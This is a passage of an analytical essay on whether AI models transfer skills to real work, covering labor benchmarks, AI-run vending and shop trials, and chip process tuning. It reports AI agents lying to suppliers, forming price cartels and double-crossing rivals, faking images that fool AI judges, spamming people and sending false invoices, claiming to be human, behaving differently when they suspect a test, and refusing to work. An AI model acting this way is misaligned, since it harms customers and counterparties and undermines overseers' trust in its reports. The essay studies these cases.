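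GDPval can't show whether a model needs data from inside a workplace, because it excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. OpenAI has also published the 220 tasks, so developers of later models could have trained on them.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already completed. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, a jeweller's client wants a 3D model of an existing ring with a different stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover.

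The model gets the client's brief and files. Three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. These judges agreed 94.4% of the time, far more often than GDPval's experts did, perhaps because most of the early AI work was obviously bad. For example, some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The team keeps 230 of the projects private.

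The best score has risen very quickly. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 10 November 2026.

| Time of result | Best AI | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

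The best result rose from 6 projects to about 99 in a year. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8%, one project fewer.

The increase reflects changes to the test set-up as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, describes the changes it made for the summer tests in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each model now works on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications and has up to 24 hours for a project. A second AI criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. But GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% in the same round of tests, so much of the increase probably comes from better models.

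How much of the progress is transfer depends on whether developers can train directly on this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety's experience with automated judging suggests that they would find it difficult. It built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the AI judge was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
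|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the room, made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model, which was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch this, and AI judges are still bad at operating such software. A developer that used such an AI judge to give rewards could train its model to fake pictures.

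This kind of work is therefore harder to turn into a good training environment than a bug report, so the improvement is some evidence of transfer, but not strong evidence. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and reinforcement learning with GRPO only requires judging which attempts are better than others. Developers can also pay people to judge the work. Scale AI, which runs the human evaluations for the index, sells training data from experts, so similar projects are presumably for sale.

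### Which kinds of work improve

Practice in a domain doesn't seem to be the only thing that determines how well models perform. Developers have given models the most practice at programming, but on the Remote Labor Index they do best at sound effects, logos and advertisements, written reports, and finding and organising data. According to Welingelichte Kringen, programming projects still often fail, as do projects with many files that have to be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side.

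The kinds of programming tasks in the index help explain this result. They include games and interactive web pages but not back-end programming, which is work on the parts of a website that users never see, because the judges couldn't easily evaluate it in a web browser. A program can check whether a game's code runs, but someone has to play the game to find out whether it is any good. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures in architecture, games and web development to the models' inability to check visual and interactive work and fix their mistakes. Practice at writing code seems to have helped the models build games much more than it helped them judge whether the games were good.

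The length of a project doesn't explain the failures either. The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the professional had taken and found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. Models can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Patel suspected that practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, but these results don't support that.

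### Why finished work is less than a job

A freelancer's brief contains the results of work that someone else has already done. In the bathroom project, the client had decided what to change, taken the photographs and measured the room. An architect's employee might have to find out what the client wants, notice that two measurements can't both be right and ring the builder. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less of this context, the models did worse.

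Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, raise the same objection to both benchmarks and to a third, APEX-Agents. They expect models that score higher to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do all the work of a profession.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require contact with the client or work in a team. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions matter especially for management, because a chief executive's job consists largely of such work. A perfect score would not show whether a model could negotiate with a supplier or learn from a decision whose results take a year to appear.

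Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two of them were the top models on its index of AI capabilities. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it completes two fifths of the freelance projects. The test was small and limited to one workplace, and Epoch AI's research is not typical office work.

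### Computer use and Patel's explanation

Patel argues that models have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding because live websites can't be replayed. On short tasks, the difference has since become small. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating desktop software in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes a much harder successor with 108 tasks. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. In one task, the model has to submit an expense claim through an old company portal. It has to read a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through e-mail and bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. Halfway through, a new e-mail changes what the claim should contain. The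 records also contradict each other at one point, and the model is supposed to ask the user about it.

Opus 4.8 did best, but it completed only 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps, and GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. A program checks each task against an average of about 27 criteria. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. If its completed tasks earned full marks, the unfinished ones averaged about 43%.

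The models had little trouble clicking, typing or writing code. But they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Missing professional knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of these failures. A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and their own experiments. A frontier model has probably trained on much of the same public material. The failures therefore don't show that models need confidential records from each profession. They fit Patel's explanation better, since the models may have had little practice at long jobs that involve many applications. Long tasks of almost any kind might teach the missing habits,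 as the gains from Surge AI's office tasks suggest.

Completion fell towards zero on the longest tasks, even though partial scores stayed high. This seems to contradict the Remote Labor Index, where length made no difference, but the two tests treat small mistakes differently. A client may accept a drawing with a minor flaw, while one wrong figure in an expense claim makes the whole task a failure. If a model passes each of n independent checks with probability p, it completes the task with probability

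pⁿ.

With 27 checks, the chance of passing them all is 25% when p is 0.95 and 58% when p is 0.98. Real checks aren't independent, because one early mistake can cause several later ones. Still, the formula shows how a modest improvement in reliability can more than double the share of tasks completed. The jump on the Remote Labor Index may also overstate how much the underlying skills improved, since a client can reject a whole project over one bad part.

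The 20.6% result dates from June 2026, and models newer than Opus 4.8 are now available, so it is not a current limit. Some later results are hard to compare with it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets the model type commands as well as click, while most of the original tests allowed only clicking and typing in the applications. It also reports complete and partial success separately, and comparing its partial-success score with the original 20.6% would greatly overstate the progress.

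XLANG Lab has also shown how developers can get around Patel's obstacle. It built 31 resettable copies of services such as e-mail, banking and team chat, and released them with the tasks. Companies with far more money can build many more. Once they have trained models on such copies, a high score will no longer show that a model learned such work without practising it.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

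Greenblatt's argument is mainly about how well an AI learns after it starts work, while all of the tests so far measure how well it performs with what it already knows. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring learning. It consists of small computer games without instructions, in which the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps some of the games unpublished.

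Even a high score on such games would not prove that a model can learn unfamiliar work, because a new game may not be a new kind of task. Developers can write thousands of small games that come without instructions and train a model to explore them, a form of the meta-learning that Nottingham proposes. A high score after such training would be a success for that approach, but it would only show transfer between games. The games also respond immediately to every move. An engineer who changes a step in a chip plant may wait weeks to see the effect on yield, and other changes in the plant may hide it.

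Claude's progress at Pokémon, which the LessWrong commenter offered as an example of generalisation, has a similar weakness. The Twitch channel that broadcasts its games has carried the notice "Claude has never been trained to play any Pokemon games". Even if that is true, Claude may have practised on other video games or on long tasks that require note-keeping, which would also help. A sceptic could add that companies have good reason to train for anything that attracts so much attention, and that the software needed to play already exists. The progress would be impressive if it transferred from programming rather than from a similar game, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell which happened.

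### When scores in many fields rise together

Supporters of broad transfer can point out that a model that is better in one field is usually better in others. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) compares Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra on three very different measures. Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects. It scores about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against 169, although the margins of error overlap. In a simulation of two-armed robots, it scores 64.9% against 29.8%, in tests run by Anthropic. The Epoch index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, which is a useful summary only if those results tend to rise together.

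Rising together is what one would expect if skills transferred, but developers could produce the same pattern by adding training data in every field at once. In a simple model, let aᵢ be the effect of training aimed at field i, and let k be the share of that effect that carries over to each other field. The score in field i is then

sᵢ = aᵢ + k × (the sum of aⱼ over all other fields j).

If a developer increases a by the same amount in every field, all the scores rise together even when k is zero. To estimate k, one needs cases in which training increased in only some fields, and one has to know which fields. Larger models and better pretraining data complicate the estimate further, because they can raise scores in every field without any transfer between practice tasks.

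Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, substantial progress on robotics tests, and three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. These results would be some of the best evidence yet for far transfer if Anthropic had trained the model on code but never on circuits or robots. If Anthropic had bought training environments for both circuits and robots, the results would mostly show that training in those environments worked.

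## Trials of AI running a business

Since 2025, several companies have put general models in charge of small businesses, first in simulation and later with real money. The freelance and office tests end when the model hands in its work, but in these trials the model has to keep the business running, and an order placed in one month can leave it short of cash in the next. Most of the businesses are shops, and there is plenty of public advice on running a shop. The trials therefore test whether a model that has trained on such advice, and can learn a little as it goes, can follow it for months.

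### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, built the first well-known simulation of an AI running a business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by e-mail. A second model stands in for the person who would stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep unlimited notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

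Language models also play the suppliers and shape the customers' behaviour. For each product, GPT-4o makes up a normal price p₀, the daily sales b at that price, and an elasticity ε, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Leaving aside adjustments for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety on offer, sales at price p are roughly

b × [1 − ε × (p − p₀) / p₀].

Suppose a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, costs the agent $1 and has an elasticity of 1.5. Raising the price to $2.20 cuts sales to 8.5 cans, but daily profit rises from $10 to $10.20. The agent doesn't see these values, though it can change a price and see how sales respond. The customers' behavior is based on one language model's estimates, so an agent built on a model trained on similar text can probably predict what they will pay fairly well from the start, an advantage a real shopkeeper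 lacks.

| Player | Average final worth, including stock | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | Only one run |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The person had no experience of the task and played for five hours. A single beginner is a weak standard, but the comparison still shows how erratic the models were. Claude sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best it tracked its stock carefully and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person had missed.

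### One late delivery

That worst run began with a small mistake. An e-mail had given Claude the expected delivery date for some stock, and on the morning of that date Claude assumed that the stock had arrived and told its helper to fill the machine. The delivery was due later that day, so the helper reported an error, and Claude concluded that the system had failed. It had also misread the rules to mean that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and was baffled when the $2 fee kept leaving its account. It then reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do anything more.

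More knowledge of the trade wouldn't have helped much, since Claude had surely come across the idea that a parcel can arrive in the afternoon. Nobody was trying to mislead it either. Limited memory probably wasn't the cause, though it is a more plausible one, because this run lasted about 18 simulated days and Claude's 30,000-token memory took 51 days to fill on average. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory. Claude also had the right tools, since it could check the storeroom at any time and the simulation e-mailed it when goods arrived.

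A helper that replied "not delivered yet, try tomorrow" would have prevented this mistake. So would practice, in vending or elsewhere, since anyone who has handled a few deliveries knows to wait. Claude lacked the habit of rechecking a belief before acting on it. Surge AI's office training seems to have improved that habit, and almost any long task could teach it. Other models made the same mistake about deliveries. After one such mistake, o3-mini started typing its commands as ordinary text and didn't manage to use a tool for about 1,300 messages.

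### A harder year

The best recent models can keep going for a full simulated year, in a version with more ways to fail. Suppliers may overcharge or cheat, trusted ones go bankrupt, deliveries run late and customers demand refunds. In return, the agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranks the models by their final bank balance, averaged over several runs. Its 2026 results, with additions from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), include:

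| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year, about four times what Astra makes, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The estimate is not based on an actual person's score. The best model score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000.

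Better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around a model) can't explain much of the difference between these models, because they all use the same tools. That leaves general skill and training on similar tasks. If only general skill mattered, newer and stronger models should earn more, but often they don't. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5. Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index with twice Astra's score, came only twelfth in the vending simulation. Astra earned 60% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that Astra did slightly worse on a test adapted from GDPval.

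Another possible explanation is that honest models earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money. But Opus 5.5 still lies to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged these lower prices. Astra never lied in Andon Labs' tests and came first, so a model can score highly without lying.

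Fable 5.2 did poorly for a stranger reason. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that the model suspected it was taking a test and recalled details of the original paper, including that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The model bought badly even though knowing how the simulator worked should have been a great advantage. The result is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would run a shop that it believed to be real.

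Developers can easily train models on similar tasks. Surge AI already sells training in a simulated shop, and *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the vending test to several sites, lists simulations of online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. Grok's rise from $35 to $10,537 in a few versions might have come from such training, or from curing one bad habit, such as accepting the first price a supplier asks.

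### Project Vend

Real customers were harder to handle. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The agent, named Claudius, could search the web, write notes, send e-mail, set prices and talk to customers through Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

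Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost. It also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and for a while it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, and blamed its failures on the set-up as well as the model's intelligence.

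The losses on the tungsten cubes had a different cause from the late delivery. Claudius needed to look up the cost before it answered, and to refuse customers who argued well. It didn't need retail data to know that selling below cost loses money. A model trained to be helpful to whoever is talking to it is badly prepared to refuse them. Shops with soft-hearted staff have the same problem, and many solve it with a till that rejects prices below a set minimum.

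In the second phase of Project Vend, reported in December 2025, Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it customer records, better search and a view of its stock. Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and opened vending machines in New York and London. Anthropic's chart of the results shows that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The sums were small, with a summary of *Project Vend* mentioning $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

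IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. MarketNews' *Project Vend*, which summarises Anthropic's account, suggests that fixed procedures and price checks helped more than pressure from the AI chief executive. This may be because the chief executive was prone to the same mistakes as the shopkeeper.

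AI agents remained vulnerable to persuasion. In a related trial, the *Wall Street Journal* had one agent run a kiosk in its offices and another act as chief executive, with $1,000 to start. The kiosk agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Reporters then manipulated it into giving away its whole stock. Office workers with time to spare are more hostile than most customers, but a company that let an AI set its prices would soon attract people with stronger motives to manipulate it.

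### A shop with a lease

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco. Luna runs on a Claude model and started with $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and decor, hired painters by phone, advertised for staff and hired two people.

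Luna mistakenly scheduled no one for the opening day and found someone at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of a Bloomberg report summarised in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn around $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day, so $500 can be enough only if it means profit on the goods rather than sales.

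By September the shop had hardly any customers and was losing money fast, according to an SFGate report relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs never expected to profit from it, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in the shop except to advertise the start-up. Many human shopkeepers would also struggle to sell candles and art prints at that rent. Without a similar human-run shop for comparison, we can't attribute all the losses to the model.

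A dismissal in August is better evidence about the model itself. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it and had to be reminded. Unlike the late delivery, this looks like a failure of memory. After four months, a shop's history no longer fits comfortably into one session, so the agent has to keep notes and remember to check them. In the first simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never reread them.

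This is relevant to the dispute between Greenblatt and Patel about how an AI would learn at TSMC. A person who had written the policy and watched the same employee arrive late every few days would hardly need to look it up. Patel would say that Luna's weights should have changed. Greenblatt could answer that better storage and retrieval of notes would be enough. A single forgotten policy isn't enough evidence to tell which of them is right.

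Local data do matter for the candles, however. A model can learn from general sources that candles sell in gift shops, but not how many kinds people on one street will buy. A human owner wouldn't know either, and would order a few and see how they sold. Luna needed only a few weeks of sales figures to find out, which is very little data compared with the datasets Reed thinks are missing.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona had a lease, a budget and full operational authority. Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and an event that Mona ran at a loss for publicity. The sales figure doesn't show whether the café made a profit, and a café run by an AI draws visitors who come to see the AI.

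### Finding customers

The vending simulation supplies customers automatically, and an office kiosk has hundreds of people walking past. Agents tested by Bottleneck Labs, another start-up, had to find new customers themselves. In the company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and had a computer, $350 and 24 hours to make it grow. It improved the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It ended with 66 users, $250.50 left and no new revenue.

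The company then gave seven frontier models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 sent so much spam that its providers blocked it, and that it then billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and wrote to them all. Most of the agents put themselves to sleep for more than half the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

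The spam and the false invoices are damning whatever the time limit. The lack of revenue is much less so. Werdelin (2026), in *AI Can Build Your Product in a Day*, describes a camp for more than 500 founders, most of whom had never started a business. With AI tools, most had a working product within a couple of weeks, but only about one in ten made a sale in eight weeks. If each of seven such founders had a 10% chance, the probability that none of them sold anything would be

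0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

and the models had three days instead of eight weeks. A fair comparison would give people with no contacts the same $300 and the same weekend.

Werdelin also found that the first customers were almost always colleagues or friends of friends, and that the sale usually took a call or a meeting. A new agent has no such contacts, and more training data about selling wouldn't provide them. Working for a firm that let the agent use its name and client list would.

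Start-ups where people still do that part of the work seem to get further. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes a founder with a drug in animal testing and no employees, although the story comes second-hand from an investor. It also describes two entrepreneurs who built two automated biology laboratories, recorded what they had learned, and then gave an agent a budget of about $500,000 to manage building a third. The agent buys the instruments and instructs the contractors. If it succeeds, it will have done so with a tiny amount of domain-specific real-world data, the entrepreneurs' records from the first two laboratories.

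### From a shop to a large company

Of the AIs in these trials, Luna comes closest to being a chief executive. In an interview with Sherwood News, it accepted the description "de facto CEO" and added that it had a board of advisers at Andon Labs. But its shop has two employees, and almost everything that makes a large company hard to run is either absent there or handled by a person.

Luna hired staff much as any shop manager would, by placing an advertisement and interviewing applicants by video call. The head of a company with 50,000 staff hires a few senior people, who hire everyone else, and learns about the business mostly from what those people choose to report. Luna can see every sale and write to its whole workforce at once, so it has never had to work out whether a senior manager is hiding bad results.

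In one simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can e-mail and trade with each other. In a July game that Reece (2026) describes, quoting TechCrunch, all the models were paying $1.50 for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should charge less than $2.15, waited until the others had agreed, and cut its own price to $2.14. It finished first with about $7,400, just ahead of Opus 5, as TechFeed reports. Competition makes the task harder. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 against two other models. The agents can respond to an opponent, but only within a business where everyone sells snacks from the same kind of machine and no rival can invent a product that makes vending machines obsolete.

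That game would also have been illegal in the United States, where agreeing prices with competitors is a crime. Opus 5 proposed or joined such cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered the idea about thirty times and always rejected it, so developers can apparently change this behaviour from one version to the next. Under the solo version's instructions, only the agent's bank balance counts, which is a poor way to teach or test respect for the law. In the real shop, people at Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with, and formally employ the staff, but a large company couldn't pass its legal duties to a sponsor in this way.

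The money also came from a sponsor. Luna has applied for a loan, but no agent in these trials has had to persuade investors to back a plan or explain to them why it failed. A $13,000 loss on a shop is small, but a new chip plant costs billions of dollars before it sells any chips, and its lenders want to know who will be accountable for that money.

The greatest difference is how soon a mistake becomes clear. A vending agent buys stock repeatedly during its year and learns within days whether its last order was too large, whereas a chief executive may decide to build a factory only once and find out years later whether that was wise. Even Luna's shop has been open only since April 2026, though its lease would allow the trial to continue for more than two years if Andon Labs keeps paying the rent.

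## Evidence from chip plants, laboratories and other physical work

A chip plant raises two problems that a small shop mostly avoids. A mistake may stay hidden for months, until the plant tests the finished chip, and the company keeps the records that would explain it private. Companies are unlikely to let researchers test an AI on a whole plant, so researchers have used smaller pieces of physical work: single manufacturing steps, simulated machines, laboratory work by beginners, and the equipment that dries the air in a test chamber.

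### What chip engineers do

A chip plant, or fab, makes chips on discs of silicon called wafers. It repeatedly lays down thin films, prints patterns with light and etches away unwanted material. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes hundreds of specialised steps, nearly half of which use a plasma (an electrically charged gas). Each step has a recipe of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature. Engineers have thousands of settings or more to optimise across all the steps, according to *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing*.

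Besides finding the recipes, engineers measure wafers between steps, trace defects back to the machine that caused them, maintain the machines and schedule the wafers' route through the plant. A single broken tool can stop a production line and lose the plant a lot of revenue (*Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits*). Most tools in an advanced plant are precise to within a few atoms, but small deviations at separate steps can still add up and make a chip fail (SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos The Imperfect Art*).

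An example with made-up numbers shows why engineers can't simply wait for the finished chips. Suppose that there are 500 steps and each leaves 99.9% of the chips undamaged. The yield is then

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

If an engineer halves the damage at one step, the yield rises by about 0.03 percentage points. To distinguish that increase from chance, the plant would need to compare roughly 20 million finished chips from each version of the step. Engineers therefore learn mostly from measurements after individual steps, and they need to know which measurements predict a working chip.

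Chip design differs from chip manufacturing because designers work in software, and a program can estimate how a circuit will perform before anyone makes it. *ORFS-agent* (2025) describes a language model that adjusts the settings of chip design software, reads the results and tries again. Such work is replayable in Patel's sense, so a model that designs chips well may have practised on millions of designs. Its success would be weak evidence that it could manufacture chips.

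### Published, private and unwritten knowledge

Much of the science is public. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, cites many published measurements for one method of growing thin films, including the curves engineers use to choose their settings. Plants everywhere also use a published standard for how machines report their condition. But according to *SemiFA* (2026), which describes an AI agent for analysing chip failures, academic studies of defects rarely include the reports themselves, probably because plants treat them as proprietary.

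The newest knowledge in chipmaking is the most private. Jon Y, who makes videos about the chip industry, says in Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that TSMC develops its most advanced processes with its biggest customers, such as Apple, then spends about a year fixing problems before offering the processes more widely. A model's pretraining data would contain little of what the engineers learned in that year.

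Some of the knowledge this work requires isn't in a company's files. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes tacit knowledge as something people acquire by working alongside someone more experienced. Written instructions don't replace it, because people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret them.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a dispute among philosophers and sociologists about whether a language model can have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that a model can acquire it, in the sense of an internal structure that systematically guides what the model does. Collins and Thorne reply that scientists judge which papers to take seriously partly from conversations in small, closed groups of experts, and that models currently have no access to these conversations. A team of process engineers resembles such a group. But because the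 objection is about access, it would lose much of its force if the engineers recorded their meetings.

Models may also be able to recover knowledge that experts can't explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer experts' unstated know-how from their decisions and put it into words for beginners. This would help in a plant that logs its engineers' decisions, though the model would still depend on data from the work itself.

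### How many experiments a year

A mask is the stencil for one printed pattern, and engineers measure production time in days per mask layer. An older trade article, Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, lists the typical number of layers for each generation of chips. Multiplying the days per layer by the number of layers gives the time from bare wafer to finished chip.

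| Generation | Mask layers | Days to finish | Full cycles a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 40–75 | 4.9–9.1 |
| 7 nm | 80–85 | 80–128 | 2.9–4.6 |
| 5 nm | About 100 | 100–150 | 2.4–3.7 |

An engineer who waits for the final result of one experiment before choosing the next gets only two or three rounds a year on an advanced chip, even though a plant can rush a few urgent wafers and run wafers with different settings together. A developer whose coding task takes an hour could complete thousands of rounds a year.

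Experiments on a single step are faster, but Kanarik and colleagues estimate that each recipe costs $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes. In batches of four, each recipe costs $1,250, so $1 million a year buys 800 attempts. Engineers typically test only about a hundred of the many trillions of possible recipes for a process. At $1,250 each, the Beam model's 100 million rollouts would cost $125 billion.

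A busy plant also measures many ordinary wafers, but it makes them all with nearly the same recipes. The measurements therefore show how its machines drift, but much less about what a different recipe would do.

### Engineers against algorithms

When so few attempts are available, the choice of each one matters a great deal. Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research set up a competition in making these choices. Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. They submitted recipes to a simulator that the team had calibrated with existing data, and received measurements and a cross-sectional image of the hole. The winner was whoever reached the target shape at the lowest cost. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of producing that shape.

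Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. Both groups could read the same textbooks, so the difference is a measure of what years on the job add to published knowledge, though a very rough one because each group had only three people.

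Their opponents were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. The most successful version chose the recipe x with the lowest value of

μ(x) − κσ(x),

where μ(x) is the predicted distance from the target, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how much the algorithm favours recipes it knows little about. The algorithms began with no knowledge of plasma physics. They beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. The team let one losing attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

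The engineers were much better at the start, when they had to find roughly the right settings. They then slowed down because correcting one measurement kept throwing off another, and the algorithms did better. When the expert did the early work and handed over to the best algorithm at the best moment, the median cost fell to $52,000, just under half of what the expert had spent alone. The algorithm usually did worse than the expert would have if the expert handed over too early, while waiting too long added the cost of extra experiments that didn't help much.

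The expert also chose the ranges of settings for the algorithms to search, which raised a random recipe's chance of success from 0.003% to 0.27%. A good part of the expert's contribution was therefore ruling out settings unlikely to work. Engineers also specified the ranges in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025), another study of plasma etching.

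The rules were somewhat unfair to the algorithms, which couldn't use the pictures. After their opening tests, the algorithms also submitted recipes one at a time, at $2,000 each instead of $1,250. The result is still good evidence that such work can't be learned cheaply from scratch. A language model that has read about plasmas might take over the expert's early work too.

### Language models that tune processes

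Yanguas-Gil tested this on an easier problem, atomic layer deposition. The machine exposes a wafer to two gases in turn, and each pair of exposures adds a very thin layer. The process is self-limiting, so beyond a certain exposure time the layer stops getting thicker. The task is to find the shortest exposures that give nearly the full thickness. In the simulator, the growth per cycle is

G = G₀ × (1 − e^(−k₁t₁)) × (1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂))),

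where G₀ is the maximum growth, t₁ and t₂ are the two exposure times, and k₁ and k₂ describe how fast each gas reacts. When k₁ is 5 and k₂ is 4 per second, two exposures of 0.2 seconds give about 42% of the maximum and two of 2 seconds give more than 99.9%.

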